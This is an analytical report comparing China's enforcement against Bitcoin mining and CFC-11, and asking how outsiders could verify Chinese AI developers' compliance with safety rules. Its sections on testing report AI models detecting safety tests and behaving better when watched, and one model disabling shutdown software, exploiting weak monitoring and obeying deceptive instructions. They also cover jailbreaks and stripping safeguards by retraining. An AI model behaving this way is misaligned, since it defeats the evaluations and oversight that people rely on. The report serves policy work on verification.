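Total computing power fell by 38% in June 2021. Rauchs (2021) noted in *Geographic shift* that this roughly matched China's share before the crackdown. The low point came on 27 June, 37 days after the committee's announcement.

Locating the machines was much harder. The best-known index came from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, a research group at Cambridge University. It relied on mining pools, in which miners combine their guesses and share the rewards. Each miner connects to the pool's servers, so the pool sees an IP address, which normally reveals the miner's country. The pools sent Cambridge their total computing power by country, but not the addresses. According to the centre's description of its method, the participating pools covered only 32% to 38% of the world's computing power, and most had once had their headquarters in China. The researchers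 extrapolated from this sample to the rest.

A miner could mislead the index by connecting through a virtual private network (VPN) or another proxy, so that the pool saw the proxy's address instead. Many Chinese miners probably did this. According to the index, China's share dropped to zero in July and August 2021 and jumped to 22% in September. Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) casts doubt on the idea that anyone could have found or built that many hidden sites in a month. More likely, many miners kept working, or soon restarted, behind foreign proxies and switched to Chinese ones once they felt safer. They had a reason to switch, because a foreign proxy slows the connection, and a miner loses money when a rival's block reaches the network first.

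The figures for Ireland and Germany provide some support for this. The two countries appeared to have more than 9% of the world's mining power in August 2021, though the researchers knew of no significant mining in either. By January 2022 their combined share had fallen to 5%. Some of the machines missing from China's total that summer had probably been wrongly counted as being in Ireland and Germany.

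The researchers consider the proxy problem modest in normal times and serious only after a sudden shock, such as a ban, which is when people most want to know what miners are doing. In October 2021, Rauchs took the zero figure for China as confirmation that Chinese miners had stopped, and a partial recovery in the world total over July and August as a sign that they had moved some machines abroad. Both readings were reasonable at the time, but part of that recovery may have been machines in China starting up again.

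More recent estimates come from Hashrate Index, a data service owned by Luxor, which sells services to miners. Hashrate Index's *Top 10 Bitcoin Mining Countries of 2026* (2026) describes the estimates as a blend of pool data, trade in mining machines and use of the software that runs the machines. The table uses Cambridge's figures up to January 2022 and Luxor's after that, so comparisons between the two sets are rough.

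| Date | China's share of world computing power | Computing power in China (EH/s) |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | 46% | – |
| June 2021 | 34% | about 41 |
| July–August 2021 | 0% | 0 |
| September 2021 | 22% | 30 |
| January 2022 | 21% | about 40 |
| Late 2025 | 14% | 145 |
| Early 2026 | 12% | 125 |
| Mid-2026 | 12% | 115 |

(The June 2021 share is from CoinDesk's *China Can’t Seem to Stop Bitcoin Mining* (2022). The "about" figures are worked out from Cambridge's numbers for the United States.)

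China's share of the world total understates its comeback, because the total was growing. Between September 2021 and January 2022, China's share slipped by a percentage point, but its computing power rose by roughly a third, almost to its June 2021 level. By late 2025, its computing power was more than three times the June 2021 level. Electricity use must have grown much less, because newer machines make far more guesses with the same electricity.

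TheEnergyMag's *Bitcoin’s Shadow Hash in Xinjiang, China* (2025) reports that most people in the industry already accepted that mining had never entirely left China. Miners told Reuters they were taking advantage of cheap electricity and a data-centre boom in energy-rich provinces.

The authorities cracked down again in December 2025. Shutdowns in Xinjiang took about 400,000 machines offline, and China's Bitcoin-mining power fell by 14% in a quarter, though it was still 14% higher than a year earlier (Philpot, 2026, *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update*). In the next quarterly update, Philpot writes that miners had moved within China rather than given up. In the latest, Philpot links a further fall, to 115 EH/s, to continued enforcement in Xinjiang. The price of Bitcoin probably mattered more. It had halved since October 2025, and between early and mid-2026 the whole network's computing power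 fell by 12%, compared with 8% for China's.

Beijing could therefore shut down much of an industry in five weeks, but it could not keep it shut.

### CFC-11

Manufacturers once used CFC-11 to make the bubbles in insulating foam. Under the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer, countries agreed to end production by 2010, and reported production was close to zero from 2006 onward. The gas still leaks from old foam in buildings and refrigerators, so scientists expected emissions to decline slowly as less gas remained in the foam.

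Instead, emissions rose. *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (Montzka, Dutton and colleagues, 2018) estimated that the world emitted about 54,000 tonnes of CFC-11 a year between 2002 and 2012 and about 67,000 tonnes a year between 2014 and 2016, an increase of 13,000 tonnes a year, give or take 5,000.

The evidence came from air sampled at remote sites. The amount of CFC-11 in the atmosphere was still falling, but only about half as fast as before 2012. The gap in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had widened by 50%, as it would if somebody were releasing new gas in the north. From 2013, high autumn readings of CFC-11 at the Mauna Loa Observatory in Hawaii also began to coincide with high readings of other industrial gases that come largely from eastern Asia.

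Montzka and colleagues also tested explanations other than unreported production. Changes in air circulation could account for at most half of the apparent rise. Old foam seemed an unlikely source, because the share of its CFC-11 escaping each year would have had to double in 15 years. They concluded that somebody was probably making new CFC-11 and not reporting it.

A remote observatory can detect a rise in global emissions, but tracing the source requires stations closer to it. *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (Rigby, Park and colleagues, 2019) uses frequent measurements from Gosan, on the South Korean island of Jeju, and the southern Japanese island of Hateruma. Wind from China carries pollution past both stations. The researchers used computer models of the weather to identify which areas the air had crossed, then worked out how much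 gas each area must have released to produce the readings.

By this method, eastern China emitted about 7,000 tonnes a year more in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, plus or minus 3,000. The increase came mostly from around Shandong and Hebei provinces and accounted for at least 40% to 60% of the global rise. Rigby and colleagues could not locate the rest, because much of the world has no suitable station nearby. Even the Korean and Japanese stations cover only the part of China where about 35% of its people live.

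The stations also could not identify a factory. In 2018, reporters at the New York Times and investigators at the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, found on the ground that Chinese foam makers were using the gas. That summer the environment ministry sent inspectors to chemical and foam companies around the country. By May 2019 the authorities had found and closed some illegal plants, according to the University of Bristol's *Scientists discover the source of new CFC emissions*. CHEManager reported that China denied being the main source of the rise and argued that the emissions were too large to come from one source. This was partly fair, since much of the rise remained untraced.

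Outsiders could measure the results without relying on the inspectors' reports. Global CFC-11 emissions fell by 18,000 tonnes, or 26%, between 2018 and 2019, to 52,000 tonnes a year, according to NOAA (2021), the US agency that runs many of the measuring sites. Eastern China emitted about 5,000 tonnes in 2019, 10,000 tonnes a year less than in 2014–2017 and no more than before the cheating began. Scimex's *Global CFC-11 emissions in decline* attributes about 60% of the global fall to the region.

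### What the timing can and cannot prove

Scientists raised the alarm in May 2018, inspections followed that summer, and emissions were back to normal in 2019. The timing fits successful enforcement, and enforcement very probably helped, but the measurements cannot show how much.

One difficulty is that some illegal producers seem to have stopped before the world knew about them. Factories make CFC-11 from carbon tetrachloride, and the process often produces CFC-12 too. Emissions of carbon tetrachloride and CFC-12 from eastern China dropped one to two years before emissions of CFC-11 did, which suggests that illegal production was already declining in 2017 or early 2018. In 2017, inspectors were closing small polluting factories in Hebei, Shandong and neighbouring provinces as part of a campaign against smog, and they may have shut some CFC-11 plants or cut off their customers without looking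 for CFC-11.

Publicity could also have contributed to the fall, since a foam maker who read about the scandal might have changed suppliers before any inspector arrived. About 40% of the global fall happened outside the area the stations covered, and it is unclear whether Chinese inspections had any effect there. To isolate the effect of enforcement, researchers would need something like a list of inspected and uninspected plants with the output of each, and no such list is public.

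Although production stopped, much of the illegal gas is still inside new foam and will leak out over decades. Eastern China may have held up to 112,000 tonnes more CFC-11 in 2019 than before 2013. That increase would be about 22 times what the region emitted in 2019.

### Why CFC-11 stayed down and mining came back

| | Bitcoin mining | CFC-11 |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Five weeks from the announcement to the low point | About a year from the alarm, after some five years undetected |
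| Durability | A fifth of world mining within months; 12% in 2026 | Back to earlier levels in 2019, with no second rise reported since |
| Profit from cheating | High wherever power is cheap | A saving on one ingredient, with legal substitutes on sale |
| Central priority | High in 2021, then uneven | Low until the foreign findings, then high |
| Independence of measurement | Strong for the world total, weak for location | Strong, but only for areas upwind of a station |

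Profit probably explains much of the difference. A miner with cheap electricity can sell bitcoins to buyers who don't know or care where they came from, while a foam maker who gives up CFC-11 can stay in business at somewhat higher cost. Miners could also split up their machines and move them by lorry, whereas the foam industry depended on chemical plants that officials could find and close.

Beijing's motives also differed. Its breach of the Montreal Protocol was a diplomatic embarrassment that foreign scientists would report every time they updated their figures. Bitcoin mining was a domestic concern about finance and energy, and local officials with spare electricity to sell had little reason to look for miners once the leadership turned to other issues.

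Good measurement may have made the CFC-11 crackdown last. If factories in Shandong started making CFC-11 in large amounts again, the Gosan station would detect it whatever the local government reported, and Chinese officials know this. The station is still in use, and researchers have also used it to track HFC-23, another controlled gas. *Emissions of HFC-23 do not reflect commitments made under the Kigali Amendment* reports that eastern China's emissions fell from 8,000 tonnes in 2018 to 5,600 in 2023, a drop that fell short of those commitments. Nothing comparable to Gosan detects hidden miners. But with only two cases, nobody can separate the effect of good measurement from that of low profits or diplomatic pressure.

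### What AI developers give off

Both industries could not avoid releasing something that outsiders could detect. Miners have to publish a winning block to be paid for it, and some CFC-11 escapes from the factories that make it and from the foam that contains it. A developer that trains a model beyond an agreed limit, or lets an untested model write code across its own systems, releases nothing comparable. Its data centre uses a lot of electricity, but so does one that only runs models for customers. Skipping a dangerous-capability test leaves even less trace, because it reduces the computing power the developer uses.

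The closest match to the Bitcoin index would be a count of the training runs that developers chose to disclose, and it could fail in the same way. If Beijing suddenly banned training above a certain size, the reported number of large runs might drop to zero the next month, and outsiders would not know whether developers had stopped the runs or were just no longer disclosing them. Outsiders would also lack the check that revealed the real fall in mining in June 2021, because there is no public record of total AI training worldwide.

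An open model is much easier to study than either Bitcoin mining or CFC-11. Anyone with enough computing power can download and test it, and it is clear which company made it, whereas scientists needed more than five years to trace part of the CFC-11 rise to two provinces. If Beijing ordered developers to make their open models refuse to help with pathogens, outsiders could ask models released before and after the order the same questions and compare the answers. They would still face the problem of working out why any answers had changed, as they have with CFC-11 and with Moonshot's limits on Kimi.

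Outsiders would also be measuring the finished model, not the developer's conduct. A model could prove harmless even though the company had never tested it before release. If it proved dangerous, copies would already be in circulation, like the gas in the foam. If Beijing responded by forbidding developers to publish weights, outsiders could easily confirm that the uploads had stopped, but they would no longer have the models to test.

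## What outside observers could infer about AI developers' compliance

In July 2026, British and American government testers published their results on Kimi K3, four days before Moonshot published the model's weights. They had learned a lot about what K3 could do and how readily it helped with cyberattacks, but they had not learned whether Moonshot obeyed Chinese rules, which they were not investigating.

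Outside tests measure a model's capability and safeguards, so they can support only an inference about whether its developer did what the authorities required. Capability is what the model can do when someone draws out its best work, and safeguards are whatever makes it refuse a dangerous request or blocks the answer. No binding Chinese rule requires a test of hacking ability, so Moonshot could have complied with every rule and still released a model that helps attackers.

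### Foreign tests of Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes two main tests by Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and its American counterpart (CAISI). On ExploitBench, which uses only flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%.

The other test was a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", with about 20 computers and an attack path of 32 steps. A human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete the attack. In ten attempts, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the most capable American models. K3 completed the whole attack once, while the two best closed models completed it six and seven times out of ten.

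One success in ten attempts is weak evidence about K3's true success rate, which could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. If the true rate is 10%, a tester who makes ten attempts has about a one in three chance of seeing no success at all:

0.9^10 ≈ 0.35

So if Moonshot had run the same test and reported that K3 always failed, the foreign result would not prove that it had lied.

The testers acknowledge other limits. Nobody was defending the network, the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, and the designers had deliberately left a way in. The testers also switched off some of the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability. Because of how K3 was hosted, they could run only some of their usual cyber tests on it.

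K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks, which is the finding most relevant to a future campaign. If Beijing had already ordered developers to block such attempts, the finding would have been strong evidence of a breach. Without such an order, it is useful mainly as a baseline for judging Moonshot's later models.

For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloaded the model's weights and ran it on its own servers. Testers sent it 30 openly malicious requests, each in a single message, and it refused most of them, even when they added publicly available jailbreaks. They then gave it ten ExploitBench tasks, each lasting up to 300 turns, and it never refused, probably because these tasks do not mention a criminal purpose and security researchers do similar work legitimately. An inspector who tried only the 30 requests would have concluded that GLM-5.2 was well protected.

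SaferAI, a nonprofit that assesses AI risks, found that GLM-5.2 refused none of its tasks in offensive hacking or dual-use biology, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test on it. SaferAI didn't need Z.ai's help to test GLM-5.2, since anyone could download the weights. Its result was harsher than CAISI's, probably because the testers asked for different things, and a developer could quote whichever test suited it.

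Z.ai can also add filters to its own service, which CAISI did not test. Outsiders need to test both the API and the published weights, because a non-compliant developer could put strict filters on the API, where an inspector is most likely to look, and publish the weights of a model that complies with harmful requests.

Even a thorough test of the downloaded weights can miss what an attacker could do after retraining them. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that ordinary tests give only a lower bound on a model's worst behaviour. It recommends that testers try to remove the safeguards themselves, by retraining the model on harmful examples or editing its weights. This is one of the few checks an outsider can do about as well as an official inspector, because neither needs the developer's permission once the weights are public.

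Outside tests can also expose false claims about capability. Z.ai reported that GLM-5.2 scored 24.4% on ExploitBench, almost the same as the joint British and American figure, so it seems to have reported the score honestly. CAISI measured 21.4% in its own assessment, with a slightly different set-up. Since two official measurements of the same model differ by almost three points, outsiders shouldn't read much into a similar change between versions.

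### Tests repeated over time

A campaign should change how developers behave, so repeated tests are more useful than a single one. Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform is the closest thing to a regular series from inside China. *10 key insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring*, on the platform's first report in 2025, describes how the platform tracks models from 15 leading developers worldwide in four areas: cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. Risk rose sharply in all four over the preceding year.

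By May 2026, Concordia AI was reporting that safeguards against misuse had improved while safety against loss of control had stagnated. It launched version 2.0 of the platform on 19 July, and on 12 August it published the update that showed the severalfold rise in its risk indices. Such a rise could come from stronger models, weaker safeguards or a change in method, and outsiders would learn something about developers only in the first two cases.

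The May result showed that safeguards against misuse were improving when no Chinese campaign had targeted catastrophic misuse. If Beijing launched one next spring, observers judging its effect would have to ask whether safeguards had improved any faster than before.

The same problem came up in October, when a Chinese AI safety group tested DeepSeek's latest model. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reports that the model's safety controls had improved on earlier versions, but that it could still switch off shutdown software, take advantage of weak monitoring and obey deceptive instructions in long tasks. TC260 had warned about such behaviour in Framework 3.0 only six weeks earlier, so the framework probably doesn't explain most of the improvement.

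State-linked testers in China sometimes publish unflattering results too. In CAICT's 2025 test of coding models, people without expertise obtained working attack code in 32.7% of attempts, as AI Safety in China reports. In 9.5% of cases, the code needed no changes to do real harm. But CAICT also noted that Chinese evaluations concentrate on compliance with domestic laws, policies and values, while foreign ones focus more on frontier risks. Observers may therefore learn little about a model's catastrophic risks from a good score on a Chinese test.

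All these tests become less informative if models can tell when they are being tested. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that, within a few months, Chinese models went from almost never noticing tests to noticing them nearly as often as American models. DeepSeek's V4 Pro, for example, wrote in its reasoning that a scenario was probably fictional. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Kimi K2.6 can also detect tests. A model can behave better in a test than with customers even if its developer intends no deception.

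The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) similarly warns that Chinese models can differ from others in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect. The committee wants American companies to replace these models, so it has a reason to stress the danger, but the warning is technically sound and also applies to American models.

### Tallies, filings and company reports

Outside observers can infer almost nothing about frontier safety from the CAC's campaign tallies, because officials can remove millions of posts whether or not any developer has tested for biological risks. Filing lists are slightly more useful because they confirm that a named service went through the CAC's process by a certain date. However, they do not include test results, so observers cannot tell from them whether a developer that completed filing ran every dangerous-capability test or none.

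Companies' own reports could contain much more, but there are few of them. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. According to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), SemiAnalysis could match published safety results to a specific model for only 31 of them. It found no safety disclosure for 813. The other 13 had some disclosure, but no results that could be matched to a specific model.

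The 857 probably include many small models that nobody would think to test for help with weapons, so the 3.6% exaggerates the neglect. A more telling figure is the nine models that had safety results available at or before launch, when a rule on testing before release would require them. The other companies may have tested privately, as SemiAnalysis acknowledges. Outside observers cannot distinguish a careful company that publishes nothing from a careless one.

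A published report is better than silence, but the company chooses what goes into it. The company can run a test ten times and leave out the attempt that succeeded, or use a weak testing team and honestly report a low score. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gives DeepSeek one of its three failing grades for safety practices. These grades depend heavily on what companies disclose, so they are poor evidence of what DeepSeek does in private. The institute also found that Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers had published fuller safety frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached. If Chinese developers published a similar burst of frameworks after a campaign notice, it would at least show that they were aware of the notice.

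### Delayed and withheld models

Outside observers can easily see that a developer delayed a release, but it is hard for them to interpret the delay. Tse and colleagues give GLM-5.3 as an example of a staged release and write that Z.ai published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. They cite Z.ai's announcement of 14 August, which came two weeks before the weights, so it can show what Z.ai planned to do but not what it did. The framework is not independent confirmation either, because three of its eight contributors also work for Z.ai, although they were well placed to know what had happened.

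Observers could infer even less from a model whose weights are never released. Suppose DeepSeek announced a strong new model but kept the weights private. It might have run the required tests, found a dangerous ability and obeyed the rule. It might have skipped the tests because it preferred to sell access through an API, or officials might have privately told it to wait. The model might also be unfinished. Business reasons alone can explain a closed model, as they seem to with Alibaba's Qwen 3.6.

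When a company withholds a model's weights, outsiders also lose the best evidence for deciding between these explanations. They can still test the model through an API, if there is one, but they can't retrain it or check how it behaves without the company's filters. This gives a company with something to hide a reason to keep its weights private, but a company that has found a real danger also has a reason to do so.

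If several competitors delayed their releases in the same month, an official order would become a much more likely explanation, since each of them would normally want to launch before the others. Even then, observers could not tell from the delays whether anybody had tested the models properly in the meantime.

### Chips, electricity and leaks

Satellite images, power contracts and purchases of chips can give a rough idea of how much computing power a data centre has. They are much worse at showing what it does with it. Suppose a developer has 10,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second. A training run about as large as Kimi K2's, roughly 3 × 10^24 operations, would take about nine days:

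3 × 10^24 / (10^4 × 4 × 10^14) = 7.5 × 10^5 seconds

Nobody looking at the building or its electricity bill could distinguish those nine days from a busy period for the company's chatbot. A run of 10^26 operations would occupy the same chips for more than nine months, so outsiders would be more likely to notice it. But watching for long runs would not help with a model like GLM-5.3, whose new hacking skills came from post-training.

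Leaks are the only evidence an outsider is likely to get about what happens inside a company, and one credible leak could be stronger evidence than many official statements. An engineer could reveal that the company had skipped a test, or a security researcher could find the company's model weights for sale. A victim may report an incident that the developer has kept quiet about.

An absence of leaks is weak evidence of compliance, because Chinese engineers who talk to outsiders take a serious risk. An absence of incident reports is also weak evidence. Not every leak is true, since rivals have reasons to spread false stories.

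The table rates each type of evidence and lists them roughly from most to least useful. The ratings are judgments and assume an outsider with no special access.

| Evidence | Testing before release | Limits on publishing weights | Protection of weights | Incident reporting | Training or internal use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent tests of weights or APIs | Fair | None | None | None | None |
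| Release dates and download pages | Weak | Strong | None | None | None |
| Leaks and outside incident reports | Strong but rare | Seldom needed | Strong but rare | Strong but rare | Strong but rare |
| Company safety reports | Weak | Weak | Weak | Weak | Weak |
| Chip and power data | None | None | None | None | Weak |
| Filing lists | Weak | None | None | None | None |
| Official tallies | Very weak | Very weak | None | None | None |

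Only the limits on publishing weights have a "strong" rating that does not depend on luck, because a breach is public. For the last three rules, an outsider would mostly have to wait for someone to disclose information.

### How far the evidence should move a belief

Bayes' rule gives a way to compare these kinds of evidence. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that a developer is obeying a new rule on safeguards against cyberattacks. The CAC then announces an impressive campaign tally. The observer would expect such an announcement with probability 0.95 if the developer were obeying and 0.90 if it were not, since officials nearly always have something to count. (All these probabilities are invented.) The new belief is:

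(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.90) ≈ 0.51

The tally has raised it by about one percentage point.

Now suppose that, instead of a tally, the observer sees a good independent test of the model's safeguards, and the model passes. A compliant developer's model would pass with probability 0.8 and a non-compliant developer's with probability 0.3:

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3) ≈ 0.73

The size of the change depends on the ratio between the two probabilities, which is about 1.06 for the tally and 2.7 for the test. The observer would need about 18 independent tallies to learn as much as from one test. In practice 18 would not be enough, because the same officials produce the tallies in the same way, so the tallies wouldn't be independent.

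A failed test would lower the belief to about 22%. It wouldn't be lower because some developers try to comply and do it badly.

If models often recognise tests, passing is weaker evidence of compliance. Suppose a non-compliant developer's model now passes with probability 0.6, because it behaves well whenever it suspects a test. A pass then raises the observer's belief that the developer is compliant to only 57%. The best remedy is to make the test more realistic, since repeating it with the same flaw would add very little evidence.

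Observers can apply the same calculation to an absence of leaks. If a breach has a 10% chance of leaking within a year, a year without leaks should raise an observer's belief that a developer is complying from 50% to about 53%. This is slightly more informative than the tally, but still hardly worth reporting.

### What stays hidden and what access would reveal it

Outsiders currently have almost no way to observe unreleased models, companies' internal use of models, private orders from officials or the security of model weights. The problem is growing because some risks now appear before release. UK AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (October 2026) warned that risks were emerging earlier, during AI development, and that progress had outpaced several of the practices for managing them.

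To test an unreleased model, testers would need access to the model itself. Tse and colleagues recommend audits with full access to the weights and the model's internal states. Testers could also easily check that the developer releases the version they tested. They would record a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the weight files that changes if anyone alters them. Once the developer published the weights, anyone could recompute the hash and compare the two. This would not work for a model behind an API, because outsiders never see the files.

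The European Commission now has some of the necessary powers. Martino Lena (2026) explains in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, run its own evaluations and request corrections. These powers can apply to Chinese companies that offer models in Europe. But the EU's AI Act applies its strictest duties by default to models trained with more than 10^25 operations, and the main training run of GLM-5, a Chinese model, used about 7 × 10^24.

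Martino Lena adds that access alone is not enough, because the developer still decides what "safe" means, which results are conclusive and when to stop testing. The article proposes a public taxonomy that would make these choices visible. For a dangerous-capability test, developers could record how many attempts the testers made and why they stopped.

Internal use requires a different kind of access, because inspectors would have to see which systems a model could change, what it had done there and who had approved it. Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside frontier laboratories, which would come closest to providing this access. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, only requires large developers to regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. These summaries would help inspectors choose what to ask about, but the companies write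 them. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) says that how California implements the law could have consequences around the world.

Researchers have also proposed ways to verify limits on training. In 2023 Yonadav Shavit suggested that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the weights during training, so that inspectors could later check the snapshots against the developer's records of the run. In a 2025 report on verifying AI agreements, Mauricio Baker and colleagues also proposed attaching monitoring devices to chips and protecting whistleblowers. Such methods might reveal a forbidden training run without exposing a company's secrets. But nobody has yet shown that they would work against a determined government, and they would miss chips that inspectors didn't know about.

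Weight security may be the hardest area to open to foreign inspection. The best check is to have a skilled team try to steal the weights, but neither Beijing nor Washington would let the other send such a team. Outsiders might have to settle for learning which domestic team made the attempt, how long it had and whether the developer fixed the weaknesses it found.

No technical device would reveal a private order. If the CAC quietly told Moonshot to hold back a model, outsiders could learn of the order only from Moonshot, the CAC or a leak. Beijing might be able to tell Washington in confidence through the US-China channel for AI incidents, but the public would still not know.

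Some influential people in China also want better verification. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) calls for joint arrangements that would let others check and compare companies' safety commitments and track them over time. The CAC organises the conference, and experts from Alibaba Cloud, MiniMax and CAICT contributed to the report, as did SaferAI. The report states that it does not represent any institution's position. It also found that fewer than 30% of the 24 countries assessed, or at most seven, had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses.

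### Signs of a real frontier safety campaign

An observer who read about a new Chinese AI campaign tomorrow could look for these signs. The ones near the top would be harder to produce with paperwork alone:

- New open models from several developers do better than their predecessors on the same independent tests of help with weapons and hacking, even after testers have tried to retrain them. The improvement is faster than before the campaign.
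- Officials delay or block a named frontier model because of a dangerous-capability result and publish enough of the test for others to repeat it.
- The CAC punishes a leading developer for skipping a test, hiding an incident or leaving its weights unprotected, although no harmful content has appeared.
- Testers from bodies such as the Shanghai AI Laboratory get access to unreleased models, and they return after the campaign has ended.
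- The final tally counts models tested, failed and held back.
- The opening notice names specific dangers, such as help with pathogens, and sets a result at which a developer must stop a release.
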